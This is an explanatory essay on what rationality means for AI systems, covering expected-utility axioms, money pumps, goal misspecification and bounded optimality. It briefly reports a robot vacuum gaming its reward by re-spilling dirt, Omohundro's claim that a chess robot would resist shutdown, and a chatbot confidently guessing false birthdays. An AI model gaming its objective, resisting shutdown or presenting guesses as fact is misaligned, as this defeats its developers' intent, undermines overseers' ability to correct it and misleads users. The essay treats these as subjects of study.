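# What rationality means for AI systems, and whether a model can be irrational while optimising its training objective

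## What does it mean to call something rational?

Rationality is the quality of believing, reasoning and choosing as one ought to. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued over what this requires of people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the word from them and often use it for a machine that does as well as possible at its task, but *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no unified definition of a rational agent. So two people can agree on every fact about a system's output and still disagree about whether it was rational.

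For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model of the kind used in chatbots, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

According to the paper, a model guesses a date because developers train and test models much as schools examine pupils, with a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, puts the chance of a blind guess at a birthday being right at 1 in 365. The guess therefore has an expected score of about 0.003 points, while "I don't know" scores zero.

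*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that where training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones, "the rational strategy is to always guess". By another standard, the answer is not rational. Presumably nothing in the model's training text favoured 3 July over any other date, and a person who assured you that a stranger was born on 3 July, then on 15 June, then on New Year's Day would not seem rational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think that language models look irrational because they are achieving the goals of their training while people judge them by some other measure. Whether this means the models are not irrational depends on which measure ought to count.

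### Believing well and choosing well

The most familiar division is between epistemic rationality, which concerns belief, and instrumental rationality, which concerns means and ends. The Harvard course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) gives the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definitions of both. A person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and does not believe what her evidence makes improbable. She is instrumentally rational when she takes the means to her ends, which in practice has to mean the means that seem suitable given her beliefs.

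Rational beliefs are supported by the evidence and rational actions serve a person's goals, but people often have one kind of rationality without the other. A job applicant who is sure she will shine at an interview, despite her whole track record, may well interview better because of it. Her belief is useful but badly supported. A smoker who wants above all to live to ninety, and who has weighed the medical evidence perfectly, still acts against his own goal when he lights another cigarette.

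Some philosophers try to reduce epistemic rationality to instrumental rationality. They argue that following the evidence is just the best means to the goal of having true beliefs. Kelly rejects this view because people often lack that goal. If someone with no interest in football overhears the final score, none of her goals depends on being right about it, but it would still be irrational for her to believe that the losing team won.

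This dispute matters for the birthday example. If norms of evidence bind only those who want the truth, then a system that aims at points, supposing it aims at anything, breaks no norm by giving an unsupported date. If they bind every believer regardless of what she wants, lacking that goal does not excuse the system. However, a guess need not express a belief. A pupil who ticks box C without any idea of the answer makes no epistemic mistake, since she does not believe that C is correct. The chatbot's answer looks worse than hers because nobody reading it could tell it was a guess, and because the instructions had ruled out guessing.

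### Coherence and responding to reasons

A set of beliefs can be judged by whether the beliefs fit the evidence and by whether they fit with one another. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, illustrate the difference with Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. His evidence is plainly against the first belief. If Tom has also tried to fly several times, failed, and believes that he can't, his evidence supports this new belief. But he now has a second fault, because his three beliefs cannot all be true.

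Tom's brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, and has concluded that he can fly. Tim holds more unsupported beliefs than Tom does, but his beliefs fit together better. It seems impossible to say which brother is more rational without first asking what "rational" means.

Philosophers call the fit among a person's attitudes coherence, or structural rationality. Attitudes include intentions and preferences as well as beliefs. Philosophers call responding correctly to reasons substantive rationality, and the main reasons for belief are evidence. Fogal and Worsnip give the example of Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although she won't enjoy it and nothing good will come of it. Her intention is unreasonable. She is also incoherent, because she knows she can't finish the count without keeping a tally and doesn't intend to keep one. We can recognise this incoherence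 while still thinking the project is pointless. On this distinction, failing to take the means to one's own ends is a kind of incoherence.

Attitudes also include credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip discuss someone with a credence of 0.61 that a claim is true and 0.4 that it is false. The evidence might permit either credence by itself, but the two are incoherent together because they add up to 1.01 instead of 1.

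An observer can often detect incoherence without knowing anything about the subject matter. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will agree that he has made a mistake but disagree about which belief is mistaken. But to judge whether Ravi has responded to his reasons, an observer needs to know what information he has and what it supports.

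Not everyone accepts that coherence and responding correctly to reasons are both kinds of rationality. John Broome, among others, reserves the word for coherence and treats what one has most reason to do as a separate matter. Most epistemologists find that odd, since they regard ignoring the evidence as one of the clearest cases of irrationality. Others think one notion reduces to the other, for instance because being incoherent is just having a combination of attitudes at least one of which must lack support, whatever one's situation. Fogal and Worsnip defend the view that there are two kinds of rationality and neither reduces to the other.

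The chatbot's answers look bad on both counts. Nobody has three birthdays, so if the three dates expressed beliefs the model held at the same time, those beliefs were incoherent. But a chatbot that answered 3 July every time would not have been much better, because it would resemble Tim.

### Best given one's beliefs, and best in fact

Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which takes 30 minutes when clear and 90 when blocked, or a back road, which always takes 50. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the motorway is blocked. Given that estimate, the motorway would take 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes on average, so she chooses it. It turns out to be blocked, and her journey takes 90 minutes.

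Her choice was subjectively rational because it was the best one given her beliefs. Objectively, given the facts, the back road was 40 minutes faster. Suppose also that before she left, she heard but ignored a radio bulletin, which she had every reason to trust, giving an 80% chance of a blockage. Relative to that evidence, the motorway's expected time was 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78 minutes.

| Judged by | Chance of a blockage | Motorway (expected minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Better choice |
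|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 10% | 36 | 50 | Motorway |
| What her evidence supports | 80% | 78 | 50 | Back road |
| What is the case | 100% | 90 | 50 | Back road |

Writers use "subjective" sometimes for the first row and sometimes for the second, which causes much confusion. Fogal and Worsnip propose dropping the word and speaking of belief-relative, evidence-relative and fact-relative reasons. They adapt Bernard Williams's example of mistaking a glass of petrol for a gin and tonic. If a barman served it to you and it looks and smells like gin, drinking it is harmful but not irrational. If it smells of petrol and is in a mechanic's garage, sincerely believing that it is gin does not make drinking it reasonable.

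AI's best-known definition of a rational agent is evidence-relative too. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define it as one that selects, for any history of observations, the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given those observations and whatever knowledge its designers built in. They imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies under a cargo door that has dropped off a passing airliner. He was not irrational, because rationality maximises expected performance, and only perfection maximises actual performance. The definition doesn't excuse wilful ignorance, however. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence of the approaching lorry, but looking first would have raised his expected performance, so a rational agent looks. (Bounded optimality, a later refinement,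 also takes account of how much computing the agent can do.)

Getting the birthday right by luck would therefore not have made the guess rational either. It would in fact have been the best answer, but the evidence for it would have been just as weak.

### Standards, descriptions and toasters

All of the accounts so far are normative, meaning that they set out how someone ought to believe or choose. A descriptive account reports how people or machines actually do it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because logic and probability theory serve both as standards for good reasoning and as psychologists' models of actual reasoning. According to the entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some psychologists have wanted to abandon these formal theories as descriptions of thought because people depart from them so often. Those departures don't discredit the theories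 as standards, just as children's mistakes in sums don't discredit arithmetic.

In AI, the relation between normative and descriptive rationality is less clear. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that the field bases its norm for machines on a description of how people reason, because it aims to build agents that reason as humans do. Their argument fits some AI research better than the rest. Russell and Norvig, for example, treat acting like a human and acting rationally as different aims.

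The explanation of the wrong birthday, that training produced a model that guesses because guesses scored better, is descriptive. The further claim that guessing was therefore the rational strategy is normative, and the causal explanation does not establish it. Many human errors have causes of this sort too, and people still call them errors.

Only something capable of rationality can be irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, contrast a person who has contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational because norms of rationality apply to her and she fails to meet them. The toaster is arational, meaning that those norms don't apply to it. It has no beliefs that could contradict one another, and it breaks no norm of reasoning even when it burns the bread. Davidson (2004) makes the same point in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*,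 where he calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason".

"Not rational" is therefore ambiguous, and so is "rational". Hofweber and colleagues note that people often use "rational" to approve of a system that does what it should, regardless of how. They call this the deflationary sense. In what they call the representational sense, a belief or action is rational only if it arose in the proper way from the system's internal states, such as its other beliefs. Without some restriction, even a toaster that browns bread well would be rational in the deflationary sense. Russell and Norvig accept that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4, and object only that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. In the representational sense, a chatbot with no beliefs or aims would be arational, so its three birthdays would be a malfunction or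 a nuisance but not a failure of rationality.

### What training does, and whose goal is whose

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers start with random parameters and use an algorithm to adjust them repeatedly to improve some quantity, called the training objective.

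In pretraining, the objective is to predict text. The algorithm shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. According to OpenAI's post, the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false.

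Post-training starts from the resulting model and changes the objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. Developers may train the model further on selected examples. They may reward outputs that human raters prefer, or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, outputs that pass an automatic check. Deployment follows, when developers make the model available for people to use. Using the model does not in itself change its parameters, although developers often train it further after deployment.

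"The model's goal" can mean the training objective or either of two other things. One is the intended goal, which is what the developers wanted the model to do. The training objective seldom matches it exactly, because an objective has to be something a computer can calculate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word, when the developers' purpose is a product that provides accurate and helpful information. Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and cleaning it up again. When the objective is a poor stand-in for the intended goal, researchers call this goal misspecification.

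The learned goal is the aim, if any, that guides the trained model's behaviour from within. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from the training objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They reason that training selects a model because it scores well on the objective, but the trained model's outputs depend only on its own inner workings. If those workings include pursuing a goal, that goal could be the objective or something that merely correlated with a good score during training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a model competently pursues an unintended goal in circumstances unlike those of its training.

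According to Kalai and colleagues, the training objective in the birthday example was a score that rewarded a correct date but gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The intended goal was presumably a correct date or an honest "I don't know". The learned goal is much harder to identify. The model may have learned to pursue points or to produce answers that sound complete, or it may not have learned a goal at all. Its three wrong dates are consistent with any of these possibilities.

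## Must a rational agent act as if it maximised expected utility?

Instrumental rationality is easy to judge when an agent has one goal and knows what each action will lead to, but usually it has several competing goals and doesn't know what will happen. According to standard economic theory, a rational agent then acts as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome.

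In the earlier example, the driver's expected journey was 36 minutes by the motorway and 50 by the back road. Suppose she is going to the airport and will miss her flight if the journey takes more than an hour. She gives a 30-minute journey a utility of 1, a 50-minute journey 0.95 and a missed flight 0. With a 10% chance of a blockage, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The back road has 0.95, so she should take it even though it is slower on average.

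But she could have decided differently, for instance by always avoiding the worst case. Why should she multiply utilities by probabilities?

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, worked out exactly which preferences fit this pattern. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms:

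- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, though it may rank them equally.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides does not change the preference.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Someone who prefers eating out to eating at home, and eating at home to dying in a car crash, will risk a crash for a restaurant meal if the risk is small enough, but not if it is too large.

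Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as great as that of Y. The expected utility of X is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over its possible outcomes o.

The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. The best outcome is assigned 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, consider a gamble that yields either the best outcome or the worst. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best at which the agent would be indifferent between the gamble and having that outcome for certain. The driver's 0.95 means she is indifferent between a certain 50-minute journey and a gamble with a 95% chance of a 30-minute journey and a 5% chance of missing her flight. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to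 each wouldn't change her choices.

People often violate independence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference implies u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second implies 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function can satisfy both.

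The theorem does not show that anyone who chooses this way is irrational or will lose anything by it, or that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms represents utilities as numbers internally. Deriving a norm of rationality from the theorem requires a further argument that rational agents obey the axioms, and the best-known arguments for this are about money.

### Paying to go round in circles

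In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C, but she prefers the higher salary when the difference is $1,000, so she prefers C to A.

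She holds contract A and has $100 in her purse. A corrupt dean offers her C in place of A for a dollar (Gustafsson's dean charges $20). She prefers C, so she pays. He then offers B in place of C for another dollar, and A in place of B for a third. She accepts both offers because she prefers what each swap gets her. She now has contract A again and $97. After 33 rounds she would have contract A and one dollar.

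This is a money pump. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy, here refusing every swap, would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. (Dutch book arguments make a similar case about credences, using bets.)

An obvious reply is that she should have foreseen the loss. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last. She would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting B would bring her back to A with less money. She prefers keeping C to that outcome, so she stops after one swap with C and $99, which she likes better than what she started with.

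Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this pump, but he has another that works on people who have it. The dean first offers to leave her alone with contract A for a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer B for nothing, and if she refuses that, C for nothing. She knows she would take C over A at the last offer, so refusing B means getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore means getting B, and she would rather have A and be a dollar poorer. So she pays a dollar to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

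### Would capable AI become coherent?

In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to behave like the rational agent of economics. Competitors in markets and in nature have an incentive to exploit one another's irrational behaviour, which tends to remove it. But this only removes weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. Omohundro thought that an AI able to examine and modify itself would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them, provided this didn't take too many resources. He expected such a system to protect its goals and itself, so that even a chess robot would resist being turned off because that would stop it from playing chess.

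Yudkowsky argues that anything that avoids waste will look coherent from outside. He describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If he wastes nothing, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds that idea repugnant, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he suggests that people may as well treat a very capable machine as coherent if its inconsistencies are too subtle for them to detect.

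These are predictions about what AI will be like. Thornley points out that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue instead that agents rationally ought to obey the axioms. An AI might obey the axioms even if rationality doesn't require it to, or violate them even if it does.

### Preferences with gaps in them

Thornley's main objection is that the theorems people cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics that Yudkowsky relies on, does concern them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

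In the discussion under Thornley's post, a critic proved a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. If an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, then it has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility.

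Thornley thinks an agent can safely violate the completeness axiom. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either one. If you're indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You haven't ranked the two at all, and no utility function can represent that.

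This seems to leave you open to a money pump. Suppose you hold the egg and someone offers you the album for it. You don't prefer either, so you might accept. They then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The extra dollar doesn't give you a preference, so you might accept that too. You would then have the egg you started with and one dollar less.

But your preferences did not force you to accept either offer. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You gave up the egg, so you will not take the egg minus a dollar. You didn't prefer that to the album anyway, so you lose nothing by following the policy. Thornley argues that it protects you from every money pump against incomplete preferences. It also never makes you act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know what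 offers are coming and you can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson had already devised a pump that is harder to escape. With the egg and the album, it goes like this. You hold the egg and know that you will get up to four offers, each coming only if you refuse the one before:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the matter.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the matter.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
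4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer you might choose either option, since a dollar isn't enough to settle which you prefer. So refusing the third offer risks leaving you with the album minus a dollar and can't get you anything you prefer to the album, which makes it cautious to take the album while it is free. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again you might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks costing you $2, and the most cautious choice is to pay the $1, although you could have kept the egg for nothing.

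Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. If you follow it, you will not pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free, or $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1. You therefore don't face any of the risks that made you cautious, so you have no reason to pay.

Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He concedes that his money pump would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. By the fourth offer, you can no longer get the album for free. He argues that only the options still open should matter, and since you don't prefer the egg to the album minus a dollar, it can't be irrational to pay.

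Gustafsson may be right that departing from Thornley's policy would not be irrational, but an agent that reliably follows it will not lose the dollar. He says you ought to take the album at the third offer even if you are certain that you would keep the egg at the fourth. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and it is hard to see why you should guard against a choice you know you won't make. His argument is weaker still as a prediction about AI, because a system could have the policy built in.

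Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. His argument for continuity relies on what he calls only "almost" a money pump. Someone who breaks that axiom might pay a penny to avoid any risk of death, however tiny. This may be excessive, but she gets a lower risk of death in return. His argument against circular preferences does not assume completeness, and it is much stronger than his case for expected utility as a whole.

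Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that because people have incomplete preferences all the time, decision theory should do more than classify such people as irrational. A critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, however, considers completeness reasonable and challenges Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it.

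### How strong is the pressure?

Successful organisations sometimes have circular preferences. Suppose three directors vote on office sites X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Either nobody exploits these cycles much or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

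Some critics of the prediction about AI argue that the same could hold for machines. An exploiter has to know about the circular preference and be able to supply the things being swapped. He also has easier ways to take someone's money, such as lying to them or knowing more about the stock market, and these work even on a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Making preferences more coherent also takes effort that could have gone into making the system better informed.

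It is also not obvious that an AI would want to fix its own circular preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. Competition and training probably make systems more coherent in the situations they often face, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they will maximise expected utility.

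### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if an AI did maximise expected utility, we might not be able to infer anything about how it would behave. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this objection from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Even a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far.

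The academic can use the same excuse. Perhaps she valued an afternoon of holding A, then C, then B, then A again, and $3 was a fair price for it. Such an excuse is sometimes reasonable. Grace points out that people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and the airline has not used them as a money pump. But if every such excuse is acceptable, no behaviour can violate the standard. A toaster that burns bread would count as maximising burnt bread, and the chatbot that gave three birthdays would count as rational because it did what an agent that wanted to give those three answers would do.

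The standard therefore has no force without limits on what can count as a goal. We could allow utilities only for the state of the world at a given moment, so that paying to return to the same state is always a waste. But the trip to Paris would then be a waste too, unless the traveller's memories make her final state different. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. If having held C for an hour gives the academic no reason to value A differently, she can't use it as an excuse. But applying this rule requires deciding what it is rational to care about, which the axioms were supposed to leave to the agent.

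Grace instead considers the agent's internal goals. She describes an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one. If the bot wants good memberships and low prices but weighs them differently at each step, it is failing by its own standard, even though an observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. It also has a reason to change. Grace thinks such changes would tend to make AI more goal-directed, though she doesn't know how strong the tendency is.

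Her answer works only if the system has preferences distinct from its behaviour, which for a trained model means something like a learned goal. Training might help supply the right kind of goal, since developers often reward results, and a system that keeps returning to where it started achieves fewer of them. But whether training produces a system that cares about results is an empirical question that we can't answer from the axioms.

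### Can a goal be irrational?

The expected-utility standard tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, whatever they are for. Yudkowsky says explicitly that coherence doesn't determine what anyone should value. This agrees with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On the Humean view, someone's beliefs or choice of means can be irrational, but not her final goals, the things she wants for their own sake.

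In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit challenged this view with the case of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will be just as bad and that he will mind it when it comes. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to disregard a pain.

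On Monday the man's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays. If he is irrational, then, it is not because he violates the expected-utility standard. A Humean might reply that he is open to a money pump. On Monday he would pay a dollar to exchange a pinprick on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning, when he cares about that day's pain again, he would pay another dollar to change back. But this isn't what is wrong with him, because if he made the exchange irreversible on Monday, nobody could take the second dollar and he would still be in agony on Tuesday.

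The same issue arises for AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superhumanly capable machine might, like Talia, want only to count blades of grass. Bostrom framed the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality so that it would not depend on the Humean view, though many readers think it does. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Parfit's man could have all of these skills, so he is not a counterexample to the thesis, whether or not he is irrational.

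The thesis assumes that being good at planning does not by itself force an agent to adopt reasonable goals. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to see what was worth wanting and be moved to act on it. Bostrom answers that the agent could have other desires strong enough to override any such motive. Parfit could accept this and still call the grass-counting machine irrational. A Humean could agree with him about everything the machine would do, but would say that its reasoning was faultless.

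## What does rationality require when computation is limited?

Finding the option with the highest expected utility takes time and computing power, which the standard theory usually leaves out. When the driver had no flight to catch, the motorway saved her 14 minutes on average. If she had needed 20 minutes to work this out, she would have done better to toss a coin. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives a more urgent example. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

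The delay can be far worse for machines. A chess program could in principle find the best move in any position by following every line of play to its end, but Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. If perfect rationality were the standard, every real machine would fail it, and we would still need another way to judge which of two imperfect programs was better.

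### Satisficing and the cost of deliberation

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, objected that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He proposed studying bounded rationality instead, and most of his work on it concerned satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level in advance and takes the first option that meets it. For example, someone selling a car might accept the first offer of at least £5,000 without waiting for other offers.

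If £5,000 is too low a level, the seller loses money, and if it is too high, she may wait forever. Sometimes the best level can be calculated. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Falk Lieder's summary of his doctoral research, describes a game in which people choose among bets that pay up to 25 cents, and looking at each payoff costs them the equivalent of a cent. A very good strategy is to look only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome, and to take the first one that offers about 16 cents. Russell and Subramanian object that such calculations adjust the aspiration level but leave the rest of the agent's design unchanged, when a different design might do better.

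In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard. He called ordinary maximising type I rationality, and defined type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player would examine only the lines of play that were worth the time on the clock. But working out which computations are worth doing is itself a computation, and it is often harder than the original problem.

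Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality:

- **Perfect rationality:** at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed.
- **Calculative rationality:** the agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been best when it started deliberating. The chess program that searches to the end of the game has this, and loses on time.
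- **Metalevel rationality:** for each decision, the agent carries out the best possible computations before acting, allowing for what they cost. This is how they interpret Good's type II.
- **Bounded optimality:** the agent runs the program that does best overall among those its machine can run.

Only bounded optimality is sure to be achievable. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must perform at least as well as all the others.

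### The best program for a given machine

The definition of bounded optimality has five parts:

1. There is a machine, M, with a certain speed and memory.
2. There is a set of programs that M can run. This set is finite but can be enormous. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs.
3. There is an environment, E, which determines what the agent observes and what its actions lead to. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, there is a set of them with a probability for each.
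4. There is a utility function, which gives a score to everything that happens while the agent is running. V(l, M, E) is the score that program l gets when it runs on machine M in environment E, averaged over the possible environments if there are several.
5. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program l for which V(l, M, E) is at least as high as for any other program in the set.

Time passes while the program computes, so a slow program loses utility through whatever it misses. The program doesn't have to reason logically or even represent the utility function, which Russell and Subramanian regard as the designer's statement of the problem. The standard is therefore deflationary, and a system without beliefs could meet it.

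Suppose a machine can run only two programs for answering questions. The quick program takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time. The search program takes 10 seconds and is right 95% of the time. A right answer is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. If the machine loses c points for each second it runs, the quick program's expected score is 70 − c and the search program's is 95 − 10c.

| Program | Score if time is free | Score at 2 points a second | Score at 3 points a second |
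|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| Search | 95 | 75 | 65 |

With a time penalty of 3 points a second, the quick program is bounded-optimal even though it gets three answers in ten wrong, but at 2 points a second the search program is bounded-optimal. The switch happens at about 2.8 points a second, although both programs work the same way whatever the penalty. So we can't tell whether a program is bounded-optimal from its answers, or even from how it reaches them, without knowing the time penalty.

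If the deadline is known, the best choice is the most accurate program that will finish in time. When it is unknown, running both programs can give a better result on average than running either alone. Suppose there is no penalty for taking longer, but the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 20 seconds, and the machine then gives the best answer it has. The quick program alone would score 66.5 on average, and the search program alone would score 47.5 because half the time it wouldn't finish. Running the quick program first and then the search would score 77.75. Russell and Subramanian found a similar benefit when they simulated a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. The best sequence of neural networks, with quick ones first, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

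### Deciding how long to think

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, especially about what to compute next and when to stop. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Once the quick program has answered, running the 10-second search as well would add 25 points to the expected score. With a time penalty of 3 points a second, the search would lose 30 points, so its value is −5 and the machine should stop. With a penalty of 2 points a second, it would lose 20, so its value is +5.

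These are averages, and a program that could distinguish easy questions from hard ones might do better. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The quick program gets 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones, while the search gets 95% of both. With a penalty of 3 points a second, the best policy is to use the quick program on easy questions, scoring 92 points, and the search on hard ones, scoring 65. This averages 78.5 points, compared with 67 for the quick program alone.

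But the machine has to find out which questions are hard. If this takes 1 second, the average falls to 75.5 and sorting the questions is still worthwhile. If it takes 4 seconds, the average falls to 66.5, so the machine should give the quick answer to every question instead. It will then spend too little time on every hard question, which is a failure of metalevel rationality, but it will be running the best program it has.

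### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to work with. A slight change in the machine's speed can change which program is best, and proving that a program is best is rarely possible except for very simple agents. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, so they ignore constant factors and ask how running time grows with problem size.

Russell and Subramanian therefore introduced asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is some number k such that, on a machine k times as fast (or with k times the memory), it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. One version of the definition requires this in the worst case, for every environment above some level of complexity, and another requires it on average.

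At 3 points a second, the search program scores lower than the quick one. On a machine 10% faster, though, it would take about 9.1 seconds and score 67.7, which beats the quick program's 67. At 2 points a second, the search program already scores 75, and the quick program couldn't match that however fast it ran, because it would score only 70 even if it answered instantly.

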